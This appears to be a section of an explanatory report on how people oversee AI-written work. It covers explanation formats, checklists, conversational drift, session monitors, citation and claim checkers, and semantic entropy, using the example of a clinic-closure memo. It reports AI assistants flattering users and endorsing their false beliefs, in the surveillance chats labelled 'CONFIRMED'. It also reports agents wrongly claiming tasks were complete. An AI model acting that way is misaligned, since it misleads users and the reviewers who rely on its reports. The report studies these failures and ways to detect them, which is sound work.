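The format of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The table gives separate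 ranges for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases in which it was not.

| Format | GPT-4's leading diagnosis correct | Radiologists who followed it when right | Radiologists who followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the single diagnosis, which came with hardly any explanation. Part of the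 gain over the single diagnosis came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format after a statistical adjustment for this, but the researchers found no significant effect in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The clearer finding is that the list is dangerous, though the formats failed on different cases, so their rates are not strictly comparable. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. The physicians in the blood-disease study by Yu and colleagues had similar trouble when their list lacked the right diagnosis. If the assistant had offered five reasons for the fall in visits but left out the real one, the missing doctor, the official might have felt thorough and still chosen a wrong reason.

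### Confidence labels and warnings

A confidence label helps a reviewer only if it tends to be lower on wrong claims than on right ones and the reviewer acts on the difference. Buçinca and colleagues showed one group the sentence "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" whenever the simulated AI was uncertain. This group did no better than people who saw the explanation alone. Kim and colleagues, reviewing work on language models, note that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately. The experiment with 404 participants suggested that first-person hedges are among the more promising.

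General warnings require even more work from the reader. Every student in the experiment by Tao and colleagues saw the note "AI generated content can include mistakes", and those who did not have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Every group saw the note, so its effect is unknown, but a warning that applies equally to all eight suggestions can't help students identify the four flawed ones.

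Labelling only doubtful claims would be more informative, but it could make people trust the other claims too much. In Sánchez's review, breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the software failed to prompt them, and a manager might similarly miss errors in unlabelled sentences. The assistant would also have to identify which of its claims were guesses, and Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence is not the best signal of that.

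### Recording the passage that supports a claim

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely opened the links to sources. A checklist can require reviewers to open them. For each factual claim, the reviewer opens the source, copies the passage that supports the claim and notes where it is. The reviewer cannot fill in the form honestly without looking at the source, and a colleague can later compare the passage with the claim in a minute or so. This procedure checks the sources and how the document reports them, but not the inferences drawn from them.

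*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested three steps, called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate", with people who used a model to write text based on source material. The "formulate" step required people to write their own response before seeing the model's. The researchers expected each step to limit the damage from hallucinations. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites that work as evidence that cognitive forcing may make automation bias worse. This may be because marking a passage feels like having checked it.

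*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) offers a loose parallel, with language models as the reviewers. A model had to distinguish vulnerable code from repaired versions of the same code. In a preliminary test, it judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without help and 11 with notes from an analysis program, but only five or six when the notes were a checklist. After working through the checklist, the model was more inclined to call the code safe. In a later, larger test, checking each of the program's claims in a separate step and showing the model which ones had failed raised accuracy by 12 points when the claims were false. A second model gained about half as much, which could be chance. People may behave differently, but a manager who has ticked every item could also conclude too quickly that the whole memo is sound.

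The checklist also has to start from the claims the recommendation depends on. A manager who only verifies the clinic memo's citations will find nothing wrong, but one who has to find support for each of those claims will have nothing to enter for the move to the hospital.

### How much does a reviewer need to understand?

None of these devices helps a reviewer who knows too little about the subject to tell a good reason from a bad one. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations define a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep in order to oversee AI-assisted work on it. The reviewer must have three abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another: to test a claim rather than accept it because it sounds plausible, to rebuild the reasoning without the AI under time pressure, and to recognise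 when missing evidence means that the work should stop or go to someone else. At the clinic, the manager would need to know that attendance depends on the supply of appointments as well as on demand, work out from the figures what could explain the fall, and see that a closure should wait until someone knows the cause.

Lin and colleagues want organisations to test these abilities periodically without AI assistance. Their examples for medicine include diagnosing a case without an AI summary and reviewing patient charts that contain planted errors. If reviewers fail, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the reviewer's role or move the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

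The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment on whether such a threshold exists or whether enforcing one reduces errors. It also does not specify the level a reviewer must reach to pass. Its most distinctive claim, that oversight collapses suddenly below a certain point rather than weakening gradually, therefore remains a hypothesis. Planting errors is useful even if that claim is false. A hospital or health authority could slip known errors into documents under review and measure what share its reviewers miss, a figure missing from the trial of AMIE, the cardiology assistant.

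### Friction, habit and good advice rejected

People tend to prefer the more effective designs less. In the meal experiment, participants did better when the advice was wrong if they used the designs they trusted and preferred less. Ghosh and colleagues found that people rated the combination of two prompts as more helpful than either alone, although it did not make their reviews significantly more accurate. An organisation that chose its review process by a satisfaction survey could easily pick a less effective one.

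The experiments were also short. Participants in the meal study needed 15 minutes on average, and the students made eight decisions in one class. Neither study could show what happens after a reviewer has filled in the same form two hundred times. But some students repeated a stock reason within a single session, which suggests that reviewers would take less care over time. Lin and colleagues call this decline "ritualization" and see it as a reasonable response to workplaces that reward speed. *Who Does What?* also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop responding to warnings when there are too many.

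A common suggestion is to ask people for effort only where it matters. Lin and colleagues would reserve such prompts for new, uncertain or high-stakes cases, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose short reflection steps "precisely when risk arises". But a wrong guess in fluent text is not as easy to recognise as high stakes are. If a system could reliably detect when the clinic conversation went wrong, most of the problem would already be solved.

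People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can become attached to their own answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. So although answering first protects doctors from wrong suggestions, it may also make them less likely to benefit from correct ones.

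### Applying this to the clinic memo

Requiring a written reason for each decision has the best support among the designs tested with language models. The manager could add the answer-first step with little effort, since he only has to look at the attendance figures before he opens the memo. No experiment described here tested the two together, and the results for combined prompts in the study by Ghosh and colleagues are a reason not to assume that the two effects would add up.

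He starts with the figures and the original question, whether the clinic should stay open, and writes down at least two explanations for the fall in visits. If he wrote only one, he might choose the obvious one, the new hospital, and then take the same explanation in the memo as confirmation. For each explanation, he also writes down a fact that would count against it. "Patients went to the hospital" would look doubtful if every available appointment at the clinic was still full. "The clinic offered fewer appointments" would be wrong if the schedule had not changed.

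He then opens the memo and picks out the claims that the recommendation would fail without. He decides on each one separately, giving a reason and a supporting passage.

| Claim | Supporting passage | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visits fell by a quarter | Totals in the attendance file | Accept: the totals match |
| Patients moved to the new hospital | None | Hold: the file does not show where patients went |
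| Patients will lose nothing if the clinic closes | None | Hold: this depends on the claim above |

He sees from the empty cells what to ask. He calls the clinic, asks for the number of appointments offered each month, and learns that one of its two doctors left eighteen months ago. Filling in the table took a few minutes, and the call took perhaps ten more.

The procedure can still fail at the second row, where a busy manager could write "likely, given the new hospital" and accept the claim, much as the students accepted invented theoretical support with comments such as "extra evidence always nice". The form needs a rule that a claim with no supporting passage cannot count as a reason for closure, even if the manager finds it plausible.

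## Can a conversation with an AI be interrupted while it is drifting?

The guess about the hospital shows up in the manager's table only after the official has built a memo on it. Stopping earlier is hard because the guess looked reasonable when it first appeared, and each later exchange gave her another reason not to question it.

### How a guess gains weight

At each turn, the software sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies, and the model writes its next reply from that text. The guess about the hospital therefore becomes part of the input for every later reply, alongside the attendance figures. When the official asks which bus routes patients take to the hospital, she takes for granted that they go there, and the next reply builds on her wording as well as the original guess.

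Training can make drift worse. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that training a model on people's ratings can encourage *sycophancy*, which means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant restates the user's own view in better prose, and she may mistake it for a finding.

This is false confirmation, and its effect can be large. Suppose the official had suspected the hospital before she opened the chat and gave that explanation a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4. She mentions it three times, and the assistant agrees three times. By Bayes' rule, each agreement should multiply her odds by

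P(assistant agrees | claim true) / P(assistant agrees | claim false).

If an assistant agrees with 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the ratio between the two rates is 3. If it agrees with 90% of both, the ratio is 1.

| What the three replies are | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent judgements, each with a ratio of 3 | 27:4 | 87% |
| One such judgement, repeated twice | 3:4 | 43% |
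| Three echoes of the user | 1:4 | 20% |

If the official treats echoes as independent evidence, her confidence rises from 20% to 87% even though she has learned nothing. She can't tell from the replies which row applies to her. She can roughly test this by opening a new chat and proposing a different cause, such as a cancelled bus route, in the same confident tone. If the assistant agrees with that too, its agreement about the hospital was weak evidence.

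### Accuracy over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they receive information bit by bit. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving word problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. A model received either the whole instruction in one message or one piece per turn from a simulated user. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to build up 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. A model that has not yet received the information about melting might answer three hours, and that wrong answer is still in its input when it receives the missing fact.

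Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. Models that received the same pieces as a list in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score, so little of the loss came from rewording. In a smaller test with two models, two turns were enough to cause the loss. Models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points, so a user can't infer much from one good conversation about how the next will go.

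Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer complete answers too early and then rely on them. The two models that translated a document a few sentences at a time did not perform worse, probably because a new sentence seldom changes the translation of the previous one. The clinic question is much more vulnerable to this problem, since one fact about staffing would overturn the conclusion.

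Newer models still lose accuracy, and some lose more than an older one. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. The older GPT-4o lost 19.3 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less, at 13.7 and 16.4, but the newer DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B lost more, at 21.1 and 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's results on single questions are a poor guide to how much accuracy it will lose in a long conversation.

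*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, found a similar decline. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions and 59.0 on the next ones, and Claude Haiku's score fell by 25 points from its first answer to its third. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation itself may not account for all of the decline.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can do the task but misread what the user wants. They report that a method based on this diagnosis greatly reduces the loss. That is encouraging for misread requests, but the official's assistant understood her question. It went wrong by filling in a fact it didn't have.

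The simulated users in the experiments by Laban and Li supplied only correct information, so those experiments don't cover false confirmation. Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the losses in real use.

### One and a half million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They used a smaller Claude model to screen out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that the chat could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on her values. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar chats.

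They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The distortion most often came from the assistant endorsing something the user already believed, and rarely from invented facts. In most of the groups of chats with this problem, it grew worse as the conversation went on. In one group, users described ordinary events as signs of surveillance. The assistant answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users took each reply as proof and moved on to a larger claim. This continued for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. These users were making the calculation in the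 first row of the table above, but their evidence belonged in the last row.

The rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale the model could still be confusing moderate cases with severe ones. The study covers only Claude and rates each chat separately. Its "severe" category mainly covers delusions and fabricated information. A conversation like the official's might be rated mild or moderate, if the classifier flagged it, so the one-in-1,300 rate doesn't measure how often reasoning drifts at work.

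### Starting again

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation is going badly to open a new one and put everything they know into the first message. Their results for two models on four of the tasks suggest that this works better than repeating the information in the old chat.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
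| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with a full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

A recap in the same chat recovered only about half of the loss, probably because the model's earlier attempts were still in its input.

Laban and colleagues suggest saving effort by asking the assistant to consolidate what the user has told it and pasting the result into the new chat. This would be risky for the official because the models in the Meta experiments often presented an open question as settled when they summarised, and her assistant had already done so with the move to the hospital. Her own later messages are also unsafe to copy because they assume the same thing. She should take only the attendance file and the original question.

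Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations in which they kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this corrected 50.9% of the failures but turned 14.7% of the successes into failures, since earlier replies also contain good work. Replacing the replies therefore raises the success rate only when more than about 22% of conversations have gone wrong (0.509*f* > 0.147(1 − *f*), where *f* is that share). The effect was strongly positive for tasks in which the model had to call software tools, but negative for writing code, and negative overall for one of the five models. A person who restarts a conversation has an advantage over the replayed models because she can compare the new answer with the old one.

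Deleting only the last few replies is a less reliable shortcut. In 237 conversations that had gone wrong, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them, but a reply's distance from the end barely predicted whether replacing it would help. Some of the improvements were probably luck, since each conversation had about six replies to try. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest interventions twice, 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time.

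### Breaks, second models and tests fixed in advance

A break reminder is a message that suggests a pause after a set time or number of turns. It gives the official a chance to have doubts, but the guess stays in the model's input, so the next reply after she returns will still build on it. The reminder's timing also doesn't depend on what she and the assistant are saying. The guess appeared in the second exchange, so a reminder after an hour might arrive when the memo was nearly done. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment came before people saw the advice, so its success does not show that a pause helps once someone has accepted advice and started building on it. A reminder would probably do more if it sent her back to the attendance file with a question, such as which column shows where patients went.

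She could also take the claim to a second model that has not seen the conversation. This removes the accumulated framing, but only if she leaves it out of her question. "Patients have moved to the new hospital, haven't they?" invites an echo. She would do better to supply the figures and ask whether they show where patients went, because a good answer would be that they don't. The second model's agreement would still be weak evidence if both models had learned from similar text that new hospitals draw patients away from small clinics. Nor could it know about the missing doctor. At best it would show her that she has no evidence, and she would have to find the reason for the fall herself. (Giving a second model the job of arguing against the claim is a different technique, with its own evidence.)

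The official can protect herself from the framing more fully by deciding, before she opens the chat, what would count against her explanation. She might write down that if nearly all the clinic's appointments were full, patients probably did not leave by choice. The conversation cannot then change the test. In the surveillance chats, by contrast, users had built explanations that no event could contradict, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely tested their beliefs against reality.

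Such a test works best before false confirmation has raised a person's confidence. Suppose full appointments are nine times as likely if the hospital explanation is wrong as if it is right. If she still put the explanation at her original 20%, finding the appointments full would lower her odds from 1:4 to 1:36, or about 3%. If three echoes had already raised her to 87%, the same discovery would lower her odds only from 27:4 to 3:4, or 43%, so she would still think the explanation nearly as likely as not despite excellent evidence against it.

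### Software that watches the whole session

All of these measures depend on the user thinking of them or responding to a prompt. A session monitor would detect the drift for her. It has to score the whole conversation, because each of the official's exchanges looks harmless on its own. For example, it could compare her current question with her first one, or flag a claim that is no longer qualified with "probably" even though no new evidence has come up. *Interpretive Authority*, an opinion piece about how people interpret their own feelings that presents no data, suggests also measuring whether repeated interaction leaves users willing to consider fewer interpretations.

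The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues used show that software can rate whole conversations for problems of this kind, but they rated finished chats. A live monitor would have a harder task. To be useful in the clinic case, it would have to react around the third exchange, when the chat contained only one hedged guess and one follow-up question.

### The Epistemic Control Loop

The Epistemic Control Loop, which Rosenbacke and colleagues propose as a layer on top of existing language models, would look for trouble inside the model while it writes. It has four parts:

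- An *epistemic state*, a running estimate of whether the model is recalling something, inferring it or guessing.
- An *instability signal*, which rises when the model's reasoning starts to diverge. Possible indicators include disagreement between several answers to the same prompt and sudden shifts in the model's internal activity.
- *Regulated actuation*, the response to a high signal. The system could make the model's word choices less random, go back over earlier steps, check a claim or spend more computation on it.
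- An *epistemic memory* of earlier statements made with little sign of instability, so that the system can notice when the model contradicts one of them without a good reason.

In the clinic conversation, the loop might prompt the model five times to explain why visits were falling. If the model gave five different causes, the signal would rise and the assistant might say it did not know. But the new hospital is such an obvious explanation that the model might give it all five times. The signal would then stay low even if the explanation was wrong, and the memory could store the guess as a stable commitment, which might make it harder to dislodge.

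The proposal gives no numerical thresholds for acting on a signal. The series left the engineering to a fifth paper, which was still in development in April 2026 and does not appear to have come out since. The published parts report no working version or test of the loop. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may depend on the model and the task.

Other research bears on the loop's signal and on one of its proposed responses, making word choice more predictable. Kumaran and colleagues' work on confidence suggests that models contain usable signals of doubt. But when Li and colleagues looked inside one model for signs that an earlier reply was influencing the result, they found no single measure that worked across different kinds of task. Laban and colleagues found that, in conversations over several turns, the most predictable setting did not make GPT-4o-mini more reliable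 and helped GPT-4o only slightly. However, they used that setting for the whole conversation, while the loop would switch to it only when the signal rose.

Developers have built systems that use related ideas for narrower purposes. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller for AI agents that users flatter, provoke or mislead over many turns. One model assesses the state of the exchange, and fixed rules then set an instruction and a limit on randomness for the agent's next reply. Its developers tested it on four leading models and found that some had little room to improve in short hostile exchanges. The controller is designed to keep replies calm and responsive to evidence, so it would not help the official much, because her conversation was calm throughout.

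*Heaviside Continuity of Rolling Coefficients for Eliminating Epistemic Entropy* (2026) puts a gate between an agent's steps that lets it continue only when its confidence, multiplied by a score from automatic checks, reaches a threshold. Without the gate, the thirteen models tested wrongly reported a task as complete in 4–7% of cases. With it, the rate fell to 0–3% for the more capable models. The gate's guarantee assumes that the automatic checks are sound. Programmers can often write such checks for code, but no program could have checked the guess about the hospital, because the relevant fact was in a personnel file.

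### False alarms, privacy and the incentive to keep talking

Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms, because serious cases are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a million conversations would contain 760 severe cases. The monitor would flag 684 of them and nearly 10,000 other conversations, so about 15 of every 16 alarms would be false. Users would soon learn to dismiss them. In conversations about relationships, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for some harm, about 89% of alarms would be correct if the monitor detected those cases with the same accuracy. This is a reason to limit monitoring to the topics with the highest rates, but office work like the official's would then mostly go unmonitored.

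A live monitor also has to read everything the user writes and respond to her personally, whereas Sharma and colleagues could work from anonymous summaries after the fact. Their privacy rules kept them from linking one person's conversations, so they could not see drift that built up over several days. A monitor that linked them would catch more drift but intrude further on the user's privacy. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the system to keep a timestamped record of the user's intentions, doubts and final judgement, and they say this "is not surveillance". Whether it is would depend on who can open the record. If the official expected her manager to read it, she might stop writing down her doubts, which are the most useful part of the record.

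Providers have reasons not to interrupt. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that chats with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did chats in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. A company that judges its product by ratings or hours of use would see an effective interruption as a fault. Ordinary training may not correct the drift. The researchers used a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made little difference to how often they encouraged users to hand over their judgement.

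Users can also get around an interruption by changing tools. If one assistant keeps asking the official how she knows that patients moved to the hospital, she can paste her draft into another provider's assistant and ask it to improve the wording. She may count its lack of objections as a second opinion. That provider's monitor would start from the pasted draft, which already states the move as a fact.

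## Can software find the unsupported claims in an AI output?

The official's manager could leave some of the checking to software. A citation look-up tests whether a source exists. A support checker compares a claim with its source document. He can also ask a language model to criticise the reasoning. Recent tests suggest that software is best at finding sources that don't exist and worst at finding conclusions that don't follow, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

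### Looking up the source

A look-up tool reads the title, authors, year and identifier of each reference and searches databases such as Crossref for a matching record. An invented source should have no match, but a real one may also have none if the database is incomplete or the tool misreads the PDF. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five such tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 faulty references but also 36 of the 71 sound ones, so its user would still have to look up 68 by hand. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references.

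Language models can also judge references, though some do it badly. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than chance. The one model that beat chance flagged every invalid reference but also 88% of the valid ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), Kim, Brendel and Reizinger got much better results from some models on 1,119 machine learning references.

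| Checker | Faulty references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier look-up alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no searches | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no searches | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no searches | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| The researchers' look-up tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

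When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught more faulty references but also flagged nearly half of the sound ones, because it tended to treat a missing record in one database as proof that a reference was invented. The combination in the last row avoids this problem, but the researchers developed their tool alongside the test and regard its result as an upper bound. Models can also mistake recent papers for invented ones. On a separate set of papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of the sound references.

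None of these tools tests whether the source says what the author claims.

### Comparing the claim with its source

A support checker splits a text into claims and checks whether a source supports each one. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. In their test of 624 claims with citations, many of which they had deliberately corrupted, 98.4% of the links worked and 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4% of the sources supported the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working, relevant links can give readers a false sense of trust.

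Leung and colleagues tested how well eight language models judge whether claims are supported. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of "supported" verdicts that are right with the share of supported claims that the model labels as supported. The differences between the models could be due to chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer the most expensive one for this job.

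A larger public test, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims from eleven collections, each labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a given document. It scores checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best systems averaged about 79.5% in November 2026. Both work for a company that makes one of those systems. Two of the models inside that system, when used alone, accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. Scores differ widely between kinds of text. The leading systems score around 90% on one collection but only about 60% on another, ExpertQA.

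Two checkers with similar accuracy can accept different shares of unsupported claims, so anyone who wants to stop bad claims needs to know that rate as well as the accuracy. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested two models on 495 claims from the same benchmark: OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and Jev, a specialised model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, and Jev cost less than a hundredth as much. But Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 23.2%.

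A checker like these has a fair chance of catching the central error in the clinic memo. If the manager supplies the attendance file, the checker will probably reject "patients moved to the new hospital", because nothing in the file shows where patients went. It will probably also reject true statements that the official took from elsewhere, such as the hospital's opening date, because it compares claims only with the documents it has.

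A tool might also never examine the claim. If the memo mentions the hospital only in passing ("since patients now have an alternative across the river"), the tool could skip those words and check the rest of the sentence. *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, compared a tool's verdicts with those of two people with legal training. The tool and the people chose the same one of four labels in 45.8% of cases, although they often agreed that a claim lacked support and disagreed only about what was wrong with it. The two people labelled the claims the tool had extracted, so the comparison could not reveal claims the tool had missed.

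### Criticising the inference

Software has the most trouble when every statement has a source but the conclusion still doesn't follow. To test this, researchers usually have to plant errors, since nobody has a complete list of the real ones in a document. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined key claims in published papers. In each of the 713 test cases, a model has to find the error and say where it is. An inserted error is at least present in the text, whereas the flaw in the clinic memo is an omission.

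Computer code offers a closer test, because a security flaw is often a missing safeguard. In Liu and Gao's study, one DeepSeek model was run with reasoning switched on and without notes from an analysis program. It found 78% of the flawed functions but cleared only 36% of the repaired versions. Those rates average 57%, little better than chance.

How a user words a request can matter as much as the model's ability. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models statistics about companies' use of AI that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. When asked for an academic assessment, the models declined to draw a causal conclusion and explained why in 92–100% of trials. When asked for practical advice, they did so in 7–18%. A follow-up message asking them to reconsider the causal relationships raised the rate to 71–100%.

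The official asked her assistant for advice, the condition in which models' answers were least cautious. Her manager may get a better answer by asking whether the figures show why visits fell than by asking for comments on the memo. But every scenario in Okumura's experiment contained a causal problem, so the results can't show how often the same follow-up would lead a model to challenge a sound conclusion. The follow-up also tells the model which kind of mistake to look for, and a manager who already knew that would need less help.

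### Semantic entropy

When no source is available for comparison, software can instead test whether a model gives the same answer each time. A model that has learned a fact should repeat it, while one that is guessing will often guess differently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described a way to measure this, *semantic entropy*, in the journal Nature in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
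2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. "Patients switched to the new hospital" and "The hospital across the river took the clinic's patients" belong together, because each implies the other.
3. Work out the share *p* of answers in each group and compute *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

For example, a program asks ten times why visits to the clinic fell. Six answers blame the hospital, three blame a cut in bus services and one blames shorter opening hours. Then

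*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give zero. Without the grouping step, ten paraphrases of one answer would also score 2.30, and the model would look completely unsure of something it had said ten times.

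Semantic entropy is therefore useful for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where the model's guesses vary. Like the signal in the Epistemic Control Loop, it misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the model blamed the hospital in all ten answers, the entropy would be zero even though the answer is false. Such agreement is more likely if the program samples within the official's original conversation.

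Ten samples can also miss real disagreement. If the model gives a different answer 10% of the time, the chance that none of ten samples contains it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Some questions also have several good answers, so a high score doesn't always indicate an error. The manager can reasonably investigate when the score is high, but he should not treat a low score as evidence that the answer is true.

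### Withholding doubtful answers

A confidence score prevents errors only once someone has decided what should happen when it is low. An *abstention threshold* is the confidence below which a system withholds its answer. Raising it withholds more wrong answers but also more correct ones, as in this invented example with 100 questions.

| Confidence required | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
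|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 50 | 3 | 33 |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% avoids seven more errors but withholds 23 more correct answers. The higher threshold is worthwhile if one error does more harm than withholding about 3.3 correct answers (23 ÷ 7). Someone drafting an internal newsletter might choose the lower threshold, while a health authority deciding whether to close a clinic should choose the higher one.

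The table assumes that confidence tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, withholding half the answers would remove ten errors and 40 correct answers, and 20% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. In a related test, Do Rosario and Atef let Jev decide the claims it was confident about and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. This combination matched Astra's accuracy for about a third of the price, but it did about as well when they sent the same share of claims to Astra at random. In a sample of this size, they found no evidence that Jev's confidence was a good guide to its mistakes.

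Someone also has to decide how to handle undecided cases. Kim and colleagues' look-up tool classified 86% of references, and among those it caught 99.2% of the faulty ones. When the researchers counted every undecided reference as valid, the rate fell to 82.0%. An office that lets undecided claims through will get the lower rate.

### What a flag means when errors are rare

A detector can be fairly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, as the session monitor did. Suppose the memo contains 100 claims, five of them unsupported, and the detector finds 80% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag four unsupported claims and nine or ten sound ones.

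| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

On average, the software flags about 13.5 claims, of which only four are unsupported, and it misses one unsupported claim. About 30% of the flags are correct. The manager still benefits, because he can investigate 13 or 14 claims instead of 100, and the chance that an unflagged claim is unsupported falls from one in 20 to about one in 87. But he has to investigate every flag, even after a run of false alarms.

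If a share *π* of claims is unsupported, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

In this example, halving the false alarms to 5% would raise the share of flags that are right from 30% to 46%, while catching every unsupported claim would raise it only to 34%. Hobbs and Hinson found that their two models caught 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 11% of supported ones. At those rates, about 24% of flags would be right. Reference checking is even harder because invented references are rarer. If 2% of references are faulty, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro would be right, and no other independent tool did better in the calculations by Kim and colleagues. Because each of these flags is an accusation against a named author, Kim and colleagues recommend treating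 it as a prompt for human review.

The calculation also treats all claims as equally important, but the one fault that the detector misses could be a wrong date or the claim about the hospital. The detector is most likely to miss subtle faults. As with the checklist, the manager should start with the claims that the recommendation depends on, whether or not the software flagged them.

### AI systems as reviewers

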